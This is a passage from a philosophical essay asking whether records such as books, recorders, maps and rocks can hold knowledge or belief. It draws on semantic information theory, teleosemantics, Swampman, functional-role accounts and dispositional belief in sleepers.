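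In a comparison of text, chess games and small images, the images had the most total information but the least epiplexity. Over 99 percent of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Most of the bits in a video camera's memory are probably of this kind, which helps explain why a large number of them is so unimpressive.

### A measure that depends on the reader

Epiplexity and usable information both depend on the reader, and a more powerful reader doesn't always find more structure. When Finzi and colleagues gave networks enough computing power to simulate rule 54 step by step, the measured epiplexity suddenly fell, because a network that could run the rule no longer needed to learn the patterns it produces. They suggest something similar might be true of nature. A reader with enormous computing power might replace everything we learn about animals and weather with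 a short program for simulating physics. Such a reader would find less structure in the cosmic recorder's footage than we would.

One of Flint's commenters concluded that whether a store of information contains knowledge depends on what ways of interpreting it exist around it. Flint replied by asking whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artifact that any intelligent species could decode. There is a difference in usable information. Many kinds of readers could extract deep facts from the artifact, while only a reader with extraordinary instruments and computing power could extract anything comparable from the rock. This difference is objective, even though describing it requires mentioning readers.

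But these measures show what knowledge a record contains for others. The book of all facts contains an enormous amount of usable information for anyone who can read it and none for a moth that eats the pages, but neither result shows that the book knows anything. Similarly, if someone copied the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology onto a disk and left it in a drawer, the model would be just as compact and easy to read as before, but the disk would do nothing with it.

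### What matters to the system itself

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute ask which of a system's information makes a difference to that system. They define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. Their procedure for measuring it has five steps.

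1. Divide the world into a system and its surroundings, choose a time span, and say how likely each starting arrangement of the two is.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is maintaining itself at the end of that span. By default, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is higher the fewer states the system is likely to be in, but they also allow the probability that the system has survived.
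3. Scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings at the start, and let everything run as usual. The resulting loss of viability is the value of the information.
4. Try scrambling only part of the correlation, by lumping some states of the surroundings together so that the system can no longer distinguish them.
5. Among all the scramblings that leave viability exactly as it was, find the one that preserves the fewest bits. The number of bits it preserves is the amount of semantic information.

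Suppose food is at one of four equally likely sites, and an animal can reach only one before it starves. It remembers the right site, which takes 2 bits. It also remembers which of eight equally common cloud patterns was overhead that morning. This takes another 3 bits and has nothing to do with food. With its memory intact, the animal always survives. If we scramble the memory completely, it goes to a random site and survives one time in four.

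| What the animal's memory still tells it | Bits preserved | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Site and clouds | 5 | 1 |
| Site only | 2 | 1 |
| Site, but with two of the four sites confused | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| Only which pair of sites has the food | 1 | 1/2 |
| Clouds only | 3 | 1/4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/4 |

If the animal confuses two of the sites, it still survives whenever the food is at one of the other two, which is half the time. Otherwise it has to guess and survives half the time, so its overall chance is 3/4. Any scrambling that loses information about the site lowers its chance below 1. The animal therefore stores 5 bits, but only the 2 about the food site are semantic, because the 3 about clouds don't affect its survival. The value of its information is a difference of 3/4 in its chance of survival.

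Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example shows that an animal may not need everything it knows, even about food. Their simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five sites and can eat anything within one site of where it stands. It remembers exactly where the food is, which takes about 2.32 bits. But it can eat food at any of the three middle sites without moving, so it loses nothing by confusing them, and only about 1.37 of those bits are semantic.

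A rock scores badly on this test, as it should. If we swapped rocks between fields, so that their traces no longer matched their surroundings, they would last about as long as before. Suppose an unread disk holds a survey of the four sites, and its contents give nobody a reason to look after it. The disk would last just as long if the survey were false, so it has zero semantic information. The cosmic recorder also scores zero if its footage has no effect on what happens to it. So do the photographic plate and the hair of the woman who doesn't notice that a man has come in, because the information they carry doesn't help them last.

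Kolchinsky and Wolpert say only that the value of a rock's information is very low. Their definition excludes information only if viability stays exactly the same without it, so if a billion bits on a rock's surface together made a one-in-a-trillion difference to its chance of crumbling, a great many of them might count as semantic. A fair comparison of a rock and an animal therefore has to consider the value of their information as well as the amount.

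Later work has applied the method to information that a system acquires over time. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) simulates a forager that finds food with a sensor. It measures how much the surroundings reveal about the forager's next state beyond what its present state already reveals, then scrambles some of this information. Up to a point, scrambling doesn't affect the forager's ability to stay alive, but beyond that, more scrambling reduces survival. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes the initial plateau as one of the main findings, since it identifies correlations that exist but don't matter to the forager.

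### Useless knowledge and useful ignorance

Semantic information therefore distinguishes a working model from a mere recording in many cases. If a robot vacuum has learned where the stairs are, scrambling that information will make it fall down them, while scrambling its stored videos will have no effect. It is less clear that semantic information is knowledge.

A woman who had measles as a child still carries information about it in her immune system. Unlike the traces in the other woman's hair, this information is semantic, because if someone scrambled it, she might catch measles again and die. But she may have no idea that she ever had measles.

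People also know many things that don't help them survive. A man may know which horse won the Derby in the year he was born. If we replaced this memory with one of another horse winning, he would almost certainly live just as long, so his knowledge of the winner contains no semantic information.

Someone could respond by choosing a different viability function. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), for example, proposes using the capacity of a communication channel as the viability function for a molecular device that delivers drugs. If we used a person's ability to answer questions correctly, the man's memory of the Derby would count. But we would have chosen that goal in advance, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that assign a goal from outside, because information that serves such a goal has meaning for the scientist rather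 than for the system. They admit that the scientist chooses the viability function too, but argue that it has to make sense for anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system usually has to keep existing to pursue any other goal. This is a good reason to be interested in survival, but it doesn't make survival a test of what someone knows.

The theory also has trouble with error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system's information misrepresents the world when it makes the system less viable. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. But accurate information can also be harmful, as when a prisoner is shot because he knows a secret. And a false belief can protect someone, as when a hiker avoids eating poisonous berries because he thinks they are sacred.

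Having two good sources of information creates another problem. Suppose the animal remembers two equally well-stocked larders but can reach only one before it starves. We can scramble its memory of either larder without affecting its survival, as long as we leave the other memory intact. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that in such cases more than one scrambling is optimal, and each gives a different account of what the animal's information is about, though we would naturally say that the animal knows where both larders are.

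### The choice of time span

The amount of semantic information also depends on how long we wait before checking on the animal, even if its memory at the start is the same. Suppose the animal starves after four days without food and never lives longer than ten years. If we check after one day, it is alive whether or not we scrambled its memory, so none of its information is semantic. If we check after a week, 2 bits are semantic. If we check after fifty years, the animal is dead in either case, and the number is zero again.

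Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this. For human beings they suggest a span between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and about 100 years. They also suggest that a scientist could look for the span that gives the highest value or amount of semantic information, so that the answer wouldn't depend on her interests. This would be a reasonable way to find agents in a physical system, which is one of their aims. It is less suitable for finding out what someone knows, because a woman crossing a road may know at the same time that a car is coming, which matters within seconds, and where she keeps her pension documents, which will matter perhaps in thirty years.

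If we scramble the sleeper's memory of her own name for one night, her chance of being alive in the morning stays the same. Over her whole life, the memory may matter a great deal to her survival. With her memory intact, she knows her name all night, and whether she knows it shouldn't depend on when somebody plans to check whether she is still alive.

The problem arises in practice with the vacuum cleaner, which might have a model of human psychology that it isn't using yet. Measured over any period when the model is idle, its semantic information is zero, like that of the stored videos. Measuring over a longer period would reveal the model, but only if the person measuring could already predict that the vacuum cleaner would use it in a way that affects how long the machine lasts.

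### Selection history and Swampman

Some philosophers think a state's meaning depends on its past rather than on what it will do for the system that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories, also called teleosemantics, on which the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions. Ruth Millikan is one of their leading defenders. In the versions that matter here, a state gets its function from a history of natural selection or learning.

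Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the standard example of a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark spots. Natural selection favoured this response because such spots were often flies, and eating flies was good for frogs. On the teleological view, this history makes the frog's state a sign of flies. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that a scientist rolls past, it has made a mistake, even if such mistakes rarely kill frogs. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as an advantage of teleological theories over other attempts to explain meaning in scientific terms.

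Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with alarm calls, where the monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and what the consumers do determines what the call means. This suggests another way to tell a working model from a recording, by whether something inside the system uses it. Part of the vacuum cleaner may have learned to steer by its map of the stairs, which would make that part the map's consumer, whereas nothing inside the cosmic recorder uses the footage.

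Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the teleological approach for their own purposes because they want a theory that also covers synthetic organisms and other things without a history of natural selection. They think a system's semantic information should depend on how it behaves in its surroundings now, whatever its origin.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1987), which Ruth Millikan quotes at the start of *On Swampkinds*, tests the disagreement. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body is reduced to its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, and that he has no thoughts at all. Davidson was thinking of the history by which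 a person learns what words mean, not of natural selection, but teleosemantics implies something similar. Swampman's brain states have no history of selection or learning, so they have no functions and therefore no content.

Many people find this very hard to accept. Ryder informally surveyed colleagues who share his scientific approach to the mind, and reports in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that Swampman was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents the opposing intuition by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to ask whether Swampman doesn't have eyes, hands and senses like anyone else. It lists Dretske's later work among the theories this intuition threatens.

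Swampman eats, avoids traffic and keeps himself alive exactly as Davidson would, but that may not settle whether he has semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. When he first appears, his brain is in the state that Davidson's was in, so he will walk straight to Davidson's refrigerator when he gets hungry. To measure his semantic information about the refrigerator, we have to say what other arrangements of brain and kitchen were possible and how likely they were. If we imagine lightning striking many swamps and making many random men, their brains have no correlation with anyone's kitchen, so there is none to scramble. If we imagine many householders, each with a replica, there is a great deal of correlation to scramble. Swampman and the kitchen are the same in both calculations, and the choice between them seems to depend on how he came about.

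His first walk to the refrigerator is therefore much like using an accurate map that someone drew at random. He gets there only by luck, so we can reasonably deny that he knew where the refrigerator was. An hour later, he has seen the kitchen, the state of his brain depends on its layout, and if somebody moved the milk while he was watching, he would look for it in the new place. It is now much harder to deny that he knows where the milk is, even though natural selection played no part in making him. Teleosemantics can allow that he gradually acquires functions by learning, but it is odd that he should have to wait for them when he can already find the milk, notice that it has gone off, and decide to drink his coffee without it.

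## Must a belief be able to guide action or reasoning?

When Swampman smells the sour milk, he stops believing that it is fit to drink and decides to take his coffee black. The book of all facts has a sentence about that milk and another about its smell, but neither sentence affects the other or makes the book do anything. Many philosophers think this is why the book believes nothing. In their view, a state is a belief because of what it does, or would do, in the thing that has it.

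### Maps to steer by

The best-known image for this view comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer" in his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. A harbour chart is equally accurate whether or not a pilot follows it. Its accuracy is like the truth of a belief, but the chart is like a belief only when someone uses it to steer.

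According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey's philosophy of mind already had what he called a "pragmatist tendency" in a 1927 paper. There he allowed that a chicken can, in one sense of the word, believe that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, meaning only that it avoids such caterpillars because it has had unpleasant experiences with them.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, illustrates Ramsey's image with the Melways, a street directory that most people in suburban Melbourne once kept in their cars. It would have been a poor guide for hikers, because it left out many trails and showed almost nothing about elevation. Weatherson concludes that what people believe normally varies with what they are doing, since they steer by different maps for different purposes. He suggests, as a slogan, that people believe whatever they are willing to start from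 when they deliberate.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong developed Ramsey's idea in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He noticed that a printed map needs a reader who understands its conventions, but a belief can't depend on a reader inside the head, because that reader would need beliefs of his own to interpret it. He concluded that a belief must be a map that carries its own interpretation.

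A map can't represent general beliefs, since it can show that particular rocks are dangerous but not that all rocks are. Ramsey treated a general law as a rule for making judgments, "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". Armstrong similarly took general beliefs to be dispositions to extend the map. Someone who believes that all arsenic is poisonous, and then learns that there is arsenic in her cup, will come to believe that her drink is poisonous. The book of all facts contains the sentences "All arsenic is poisonous" and "There is arsenic in this cup", but it has no disposition to draw a conclusion from them.

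### The functional role of belief

Any given belief can lead to different kinds of behaviour, depending on what the believer wants. A man who believes that the ice on a pond is thin may walk round it or, if he wants to get rid of a rival, invite the rival to skate on it. Logins (2021), in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, describes the standard model, on which a belief and a desire together explain an action. For example, someone buys a house because she wants to be happy and believes that buying a house is the best way to become happy.

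A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and the effects it typically has in combination with other states. Perception and other evidence typically cause beliefs, and further evidence can remove them. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, and with one another to produce more beliefs. A sleeper's belief about her name keeps this role, because it would guide her if someone woke her.

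The cosmic recorder has part of this role, since a battle causes footage of the battle. But suppose it films a magician who appears to saw a woman in half, and an hour later films the same woman eating supper. A spectator fooled by the trick would change his mind when he saw her. The recorder only stores the second scene along with the first. It cannot treat one piece of footage as a reason to doubt another, and it does not act on either.

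One might object that books guide people's actions all the time. If a driver reads that a bridge is down, she turns back. But she turns back because she believes what she has read. If she takes the book for a novel, she will drive on, even though the sentence on the page is the same. The sentence is one cause of a belief that guides her, and the belief is hers. (A notebook that its owner relies on every day is a harder case, because the owner and the notebook might play the role together.)

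### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor's theory of belief seems more favourable to the idea that the book has beliefs. He argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in a mental code, or language of thought. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he used the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's image of a "belief box". On this picture, to believe that it is raining is to have a mental sentence with that meaning in the box. If a belief is a stored sentence, the book of all facts might seem to be the fullest possible belief box.

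Fodor's box stands for a way the mind uses a sentence, not a place. The same mental sentence can be part of a belief, a hope or a fear, depending on how the mind uses it. Suppose a smuggler wants his ship to arrive after the customs officers have gone home. If he believes it will be late, he will have a leisurely dinner before going to the harbour. If he only hopes so, he will be there on time. The sentence "The ship will be late" is the same in both cases, but it counts as a belief only when he relies on it.

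Fodor thought that mental sentences get their meanings from causal connections between mental symbols and things in the world, not from how the sentences are used. A defender of the book could therefore say that its sentences have their meanings without any help from readers. This would be controversial, but even if it were true, it would not give the book any beliefs, because nothing that happens in the book makes its sentences things it believes rather than things it fears.

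### Having effects because of what one indicates

A record can have effects that don't depend on its content. If the book of all facts fell off its shelf and woke the cat, it would do so because of its weight. Dretske, whose earlier account required information to cause a belief, took up this difference in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano singing about love may shatter a glass with a high note, but the same note would have shattered it if the words had meant something else. Dretske wanted to know how the meaning of a state inside an animal could, by contrast, help explain what happens next.

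Dretske's answer depends on learning. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is toxic, and gets sick. When the jay saw the butterfly, its brain went into a state that generally occurs only when a monarch is present. After the jay gets sick, its brain changes so that this state makes it avoid the butterfly. The state gained this control over the jay's behaviour because it indicates monarchs, so what it indicates helps explain why the jay later refuses another one. Dretske counts such a state as a belief. The belief is mistaken if the jay refuses a viceroy because it looks like a monarch.

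The contents of the book and the cosmic recorder have never acquired any such control. The recorder may give off heat that warms a passing astronaut, but it would give off about as much heat if it had filmed something else.

Dretske's requirement would be too strict if it applied to each belief separately. A woman who hears for the first time that a bridge is down can turn round at once, although she has never been rewarded or punished for acting on that belief. A man who knows which horse won the Derby in the year he was born may never act on that knowledge. The requirement is more plausible as an account of how a system comes to have beliefs. Once some of an animal's internal states guide its behaviour because of what they indicate, it can form others of the same kind that it never uses.

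### Nothing for an interpreter to predict

Interpretationists explain belief from the point of view of someone observing and interpreting behaviour. Daniel Dennett, in "True Believers" (1981), describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. We suppose that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety this way is a believer.

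Dennett considers the objection that the method works for a lectern. We could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we could predict this without attributing beliefs to the lectern, so the beliefs add nothing. The same is true of the book. Suppose it stands next to another book that contains the negation of each of its sentences. If we credit one book with believing every truth and the other with believing every falsehood, we will still predict that both will stay on the shelf.

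John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. A simple one may believe that the room is too hot, too cold, or all right. McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought such a simple example made it clearer what we are doing when we ascribe them. If the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, we can expect it to turn on the heating, which makes it a better candidate for a believer than a book containing every truth.

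Critics such as John Searle found it absurd that a thermostat might believe anything. If they are right, belief requires more than the control of behaviour, and the case that the book believes anything is even weaker, because the book doesn't control anything.

An interpreter also has to look at more than one action. In Weatherson's example, two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, can each choose one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was in fact the Red Sox. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that B pays more than A if they win this year, and chooses B. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead. Suppose he is 95 percent sure it was 2004 and thinks this doubt has no bearing on the Red Sox's chances now. If their chance of winning is r, A is worth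 50r dollars to him and B is worth at least 0.95 × 60r, or 57r, so he also chooses B.

Mack and Sully do the same thing, but only Sully reasons from the fact that the Red Sox won in 2004. Weatherson thinks belief depends on what goes into a person's deliberation, which can be very different from what one would guess from the result. An interpretationist can reply that other choices would reveal the difference, since Mack would be more reluctant than Sully to bet his house on that win. Either way, Sully's belief affects his reasoning even when it doesn't change his choice.

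### Moving the go-kart

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* turns the idea that knowledge guides action into a physical test. Flint begins with a computer searching the sky for a satellite, with only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer has a fair chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. As it collects observations, it settles on one position, and by the time it is ready to transmit, it will fail if the satellite is anywhere else. So acquiring knowledge also makes the computer more dependent on things being a certain way, although we usually think of knowledge as making us more adaptable.

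To detect this dependence, Flint proposes to "kidnap" an agent. We let it get used to one environment, suddenly move it to another, and compare how well it does there with how well it would have done had it started there. We repeat this with many similar environments. The more consistently the move harms its performance, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the first environment.

He applies the test to go-karts. One has a camera and a computer that works out the shape of the coming turn and plans for it. Another drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. A third drives in the same way as the second but saves all its sensor readings on a hard drive. Just as each kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left turn. Suppose the karts then take the following times to get round it:

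| Kart | Left turn from the start | Left turn after the swap | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from a model of the turn | 5 seconds | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Drives until it hits a wall | 9 seconds | 9 seconds | none |
| Drives until it hits a wall, and records everything | 9 seconds | 9 seconds | none |

The planning kart loses time because it has already begun to turn right, while the other two were going to hit the wall anyway. The recording kart has the most mutual information with the course, but its recording doesn't affect how it drives, so by Flint's test it has accumulated no more knowledge than the kart without a hard drive. Flint wanted this result, and none of his earlier proposals had produced it.

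The test is better at detecting belief than knowledge. Suppose the planning kart's camera is faulty, and the kart takes the right turn for a sharp left. It will still do badly in most of the turns we could move it to, because it has committed to a sharp left. It would then pass the test for accumulated knowledge, although its expectation is false. The test can also count damage as knowledge. If a rough course bends a kart's axle, the kart will do worse on a smooth course than if it had started there, but a bent axle is not a belief about the rough course.

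### The ship that sinks

Flint's own counterexample is the ship that sinks with its map unused. Since nobody acts on the map, moving the ship to a different coast would not worsen its performance. By this test, the ship carries no knowledge, though Flint counts the map as knowledge.

The difficulty comes partly from considering only what the crew actually do. The woman who drew the map could have brought the ship into a bay at night. If someone had first secretly swapped the coast for a different one, she would have run the ship aground. A wider version of Flint's test could therefore detect her knowledge of the coastline, even if nobody ever asks her to use it.

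The map, by contrast, would not steer anything if we gave it the same task. A comment on Flint's post proposes measuring the map's knowledge relative to an agent. By this measure, the parchment accumulates knowledge of the coastline that is accessible to a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coastline by looking at the parchment instead of the coast. With the map, he might reach a village on time from many more starting points and in many more kinds of weather. The commenter recognized that the proposal needs more work, because a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for the map. But it does explain why a map is better than ten thousand hours of footage of the same coast, which the helmsman would have to watch before he could steer by it.

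Another comment describes a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron and so must treat them the same way. If someone hands him a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently. The paper removes a limitation on what the smith can do, but not on the paper itself, which has no choice of what to do in either case.

### Creatures that cannot act

If a belief must be able to guide action, nothing incapable of action could have beliefs. Galen Strawson tests this in *Mental Reality* (1994) by imagining creatures called the Weather Watchers, who take a passionate interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, and may believe that it is about to rain and hope that it won't. But they can't move or communicate, and Strawson stipulates that they have no dispositions to behave, because they lack the physical equipment for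 it. He sees no contradiction in this description.

If Strawson is right, the ability to act is not necessary for belief. A Dennettian interpreter watching a field of these creatures would have no more behaviour to predict than if he were watching a row of books, so he would wrongly conclude that they believed nothing.

Someone who ties belief to action might reply that a Weather Watcher's belief would guide its behaviour if it had limbs. But something similar seems true of the book, since we could put it inside a robot that reads it and acts accordingly. The robot, however, would need machinery to find the right page, understand the sentence and work out what to do. The Weather Watcher already understands that rain is coming and wants to stay dry. Given legs and nerves to control them, it could walk to shelter for the same reasons a person would. The reply is reasonable, though it makes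 belief depend on what would happen if a creature had a very different body.

The Weather Watchers' beliefs affect what else they think and feel. If a Watcher sees dark clouds in the west and feels a west wind, it can conclude that rain is on the way. If the clouds then pass without rain, it may be surprised and relieved, and trust such clouds less next time. Nothing like this happens in the book of all facts, so a philosopher can count the Weather Watchers as believers without counting the book as one.

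### Achilles's notebook

The book contains every conclusion that a Weather Watcher could ever correctly draw. Its defender might therefore say that it has no need to draw them. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows what is wrong with this defence. Achilles shows the tortoise an argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
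- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the tortoise still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles has to add D, that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, he is still writing, and the notebook is nearly full.

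However many sentences Achilles writes, the tortoise still has to make the step to Z. Replacing the step with a sentence that describes it only gives the tortoise another premise. To infer Z, he has to come to accept it because he accepts A and B. Ramsey and Armstrong avoid the problem by treating at least some general beliefs as habits of judging, which don't have to appear among the premises.

The book of all facts contains A, B, Z and every statement that Achilles adds, but A and B are not the reason it contains Z. If a printer changed B to a falsehood, Z would stay in the book. A person who believed Z only because of A and B would normally become less confident of Z if she found out that B was false. The book therefore has the same deficiency as Ingrid, who had good evidence about her neighbourhood but did not base her belief on it, though she at least had the belief.

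This doesn't show that a physical thing can't make inferences. A calculator's circuits carry out the steps of addition, which a printed wiring diagram doesn't do, so the calculator can add two numbers without further rules for applying the rules of addition.

### Which requirement survives

Each part of the functional role seems to be missing from some beliefs. The Weather Watchers can't act on theirs. A man may be so sure of his brother's innocence that no evidence would change his mind, but he still believes it, as he shows by selling his house to pay the lawyers. Ramsey's chicken acts on its belief about the caterpillar by leaving it alone, but probably doesn't draw any conclusions from that belief.

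Some philosophers would keep a stronger requirement and reject one of these examples. Williamson ties belief to reliance in practical reasoning and uses this to separate beliefs from other attitudes. A primitive creature that merely wants food to be present doesn't reason from the premise that it is there. Someone who takes a leap of faith and believes in God does reason from the premise that God exists, even if she knows that she doesn't know it. A nervous examinee who guesses the right date is not much inclined to rely on it, so it is unclear whether he believes or knows it. If practical reasoning must be able to lead to action, this requirement is hard to reconcile with the Weather Watchers. Their case is stipulated, so a philosopher with a good theory of belief might reasonably deny that it is possible.

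But it is much harder to find a belief that has no part of the role at all. Suppose the words "It will rain on Thursday" run through a Weather Watcher's mind, but it expects nothing because of them, draws no conclusions from them, feels no dread, and isn't surprised when Thursday is dry. It has the words in its head much as a person may have a tune in hers, and there seems to be no reason to say it believes them.

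The remaining requirement is therefore weak. A state is a belief only if the system that has it can use its content in some way, by acting on it, reasoning from it or giving it up in the face of evidence. Meeting this requirement is not obviously enough for belief, since a thermostat may meet it. "Giving it up" must also be read strictly, as giving it up because of the evidence. A camera that records over its oldest footage does so because the disk is full, and would do so even if everything else on the disk confirmed that footage. The book of all facts and the cosmic recorder fail even this weak requirement, so they believe nothing.

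### Knowledge as an ability

To conclude that they also know nothing, we need the further premise that knowledge requires belief. John Hyman thinks it is a mistake to start from belief. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is worth more than true belief, given that a guide with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well. Hyman (2010) argues in *The road to Larissa* that nobody can solve this puzzle while thinking of knowledge as a kind of belief. If he is right, a record might seem to escape the argument, because it could know things without believing them.

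But Hyman's alternative is no better for the record. As Andrei Buckareff explains in his 2016 review of *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, Hyman holds that to know a fact is to have the ability to be guided by it. Hyman starts from explanations such as "James went to church because it would please his mother". This explanation can't be right if going to church would not please her. According to Hyman, it also implies that James knew it would. If James had merely guessed correctly, he would have gone because of his guess, not because the fact guided him.

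The ability doesn't have to involve moving one's body. In his earlier work, Hyman included believing, wanting and doubting among the things that a person can do for reasons that are facts. So if a Weather Watcher doubts that it will rain, and does so because the wind has changed, it could have knowledge. The book of all facts can't do or doubt anything for reasons that are facts.

Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, builds on Hyman's account to argue that some knowledge involves no belief. She suggests that a belief usually gives us the ability to use a fact as a reason, but that an intention does so when we know what we are intentionally doing. If a man thinks he is drinking his own coffee and learns that the cup is someone else's, he puts it down and picks up his own rather than just changing his mind about whose coffee he is drinking, because the mistake was in what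 he was doing. Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, goes further and argues that all knowledge is knowledge of how to act. These philosophers all loosen or break the connection between knowledge and belief, but they require abilities that a record also lacks.

Pavese argues in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility* that intentional action is action guided by knowledge. For example, a person can intentionally sabotage a rival by drugging his drink only if she knows that the drug will harm his performance. Even if this is right, it doesn't prove that the book knows nothing, since it leaves open whether something that never acts can have knowledge.

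Buckareff finds Hyman's proposal attractive but isn't entirely convinced. One reason for doubt is a familiar example in epistemology. A man is driving through a district full of fake barns, which look real from the road, and happens to stop at the only real one to shelter from a storm. He seems to go there because it is a barn, so that fact seems to guide him. Many philosophers nevertheless deny that he knows it is a barn, since he would have made the same judgment about any of the fakes. If they are right, a fact can guide someone who doesn't know it. That would be a problem for Hyman's definition, but it wouldn't support the claim that the book has knowledge, since no fact guides the book.

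Williamson also connects knowledge with action, though he doesn't define it as an ability. In an example that Logins defends, a burglar risks discovery by spending all night ransacking a house. Saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house explains this better than saying only that he had a true belief that there was one. He might have had that belief only because someone told him that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. In that case, he would probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond is less likely to give up, because his belief doesn't depend on a falsehood that he will soon discover.

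One can object that the burglar's beliefs alone explain his persistence. At any point in the night, he keeps searching because he still believes the diamond is there. This seems right if we can mention his beliefs throughout the night. But if we can mention only his state of mind when he entered the house, his knowledge is a better guide than his beliefs to how long he will stay. Logins adds that even if we could explain every action without mentioning knowledge, we would still need it to explain some emotions and other attitudes.

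Suppose the owner of the house keeps an inventory in her desk that says which drawer the diamond is in. The burglar doesn't know which drawer to try, and he never opens the desk. The inventory has been there for years and contains more information about the diamond than he has. But his knowledge helps to explain why he is still searching at dawn, while the inventory explains nothing that happens that night.

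## How can sleeping people, notebooks and libraries hold knowledge?

The owner of the house may be asleep upstairs while the burglar searches. She knows which drawer the diamond is in, but her knowledge has no more effect that night than the inventory in her desk. If she knows where the diamond is and the inventory doesn't, the difference must be in what each could do in other circumstances.

Most people credit sleepers with beliefs. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, told participants about Dave, who had studied for a history exam and then slept through it. When asked whether Dave believed, while asleep, that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, 83 percent said he did. In another story, Alex falls asleep during a horror film about creatures that hatch in taps, and 89 percent said he still believed that only water would come out of the tap.

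### Dispositions that something blocks

A sleeper's belief is a disposition, and a disposition can last while nothing brings it out. Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, describes dispositions using two terms from the philosopher Robert Audi. "Realization conditions" bring a disposition out, and "constitutive manifestations" are what happens when they do. Pressure is a realization condition for a glass's fragility, and breaking is the manifestation. For the sleeper's belief about her name, one realization condition is someone asking her name, and one manifestation is her answering.

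A fragile glass in careful packaging may survive a blow, so we can't define a fragile glass as one that would break if someone struck it. Rose and Schaffer take this example from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who said that the packaging "masks" the fragility. Sleep masks the sleeper's disposition to answer in the same way. If a visitor quietly asks her name, she will go on sleeping, but she still has the disposition, and waking her removes the mask, as unpacking does for the glass.

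The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a similar difficulty for philosophers who define belief by behaviour. A recently paralysed man may believe that it is raining and not reach for his umbrella. These philosophers can say that he would reach for it if he recovered, but other exceptions will need other conditions, and the list may never end. They can reply that even laws of physics often hold only when other things are equal.

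Now suppose a man is in a coma after a fall because swelling is pressing on the parts of his brain that keep him awake. The connections that store his daughter's name are intact. Shouting the question at him has no effect, so he is further from answering than the sleeper, but when the swelling goes down he says her name at once. The natural conclusion is that he knew it all along. If he had died of an infection on Thursday instead of waking on Friday, nobody would have found out what he knew, but his death couldn't have changed what he knew on Wednesday, just as a fragile glass is fragile even if nobody ever unpacks it.

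A frozen brain is a more extreme case. Suppose surgeons could cool a woman's brain until all activity in it stopped, keep it that way for a century, and then restore it so that she woke with her memories. Unlike a sleeper's brain, which stays active all night, hers would be as inactive as a book. Some people will say that she is dead during that century and so knows nothing. Others will say that she still exists, in something like a very deep sleep. The theory of knowledge can't settle what it takes for a person to go on existing. But if she does still exist, the inactivity of her brain seems no better a reason for denying that she knows her name than the inactivity of a sleeper's belief is for denying that the sleeper knows his.

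### How much repair is too much?

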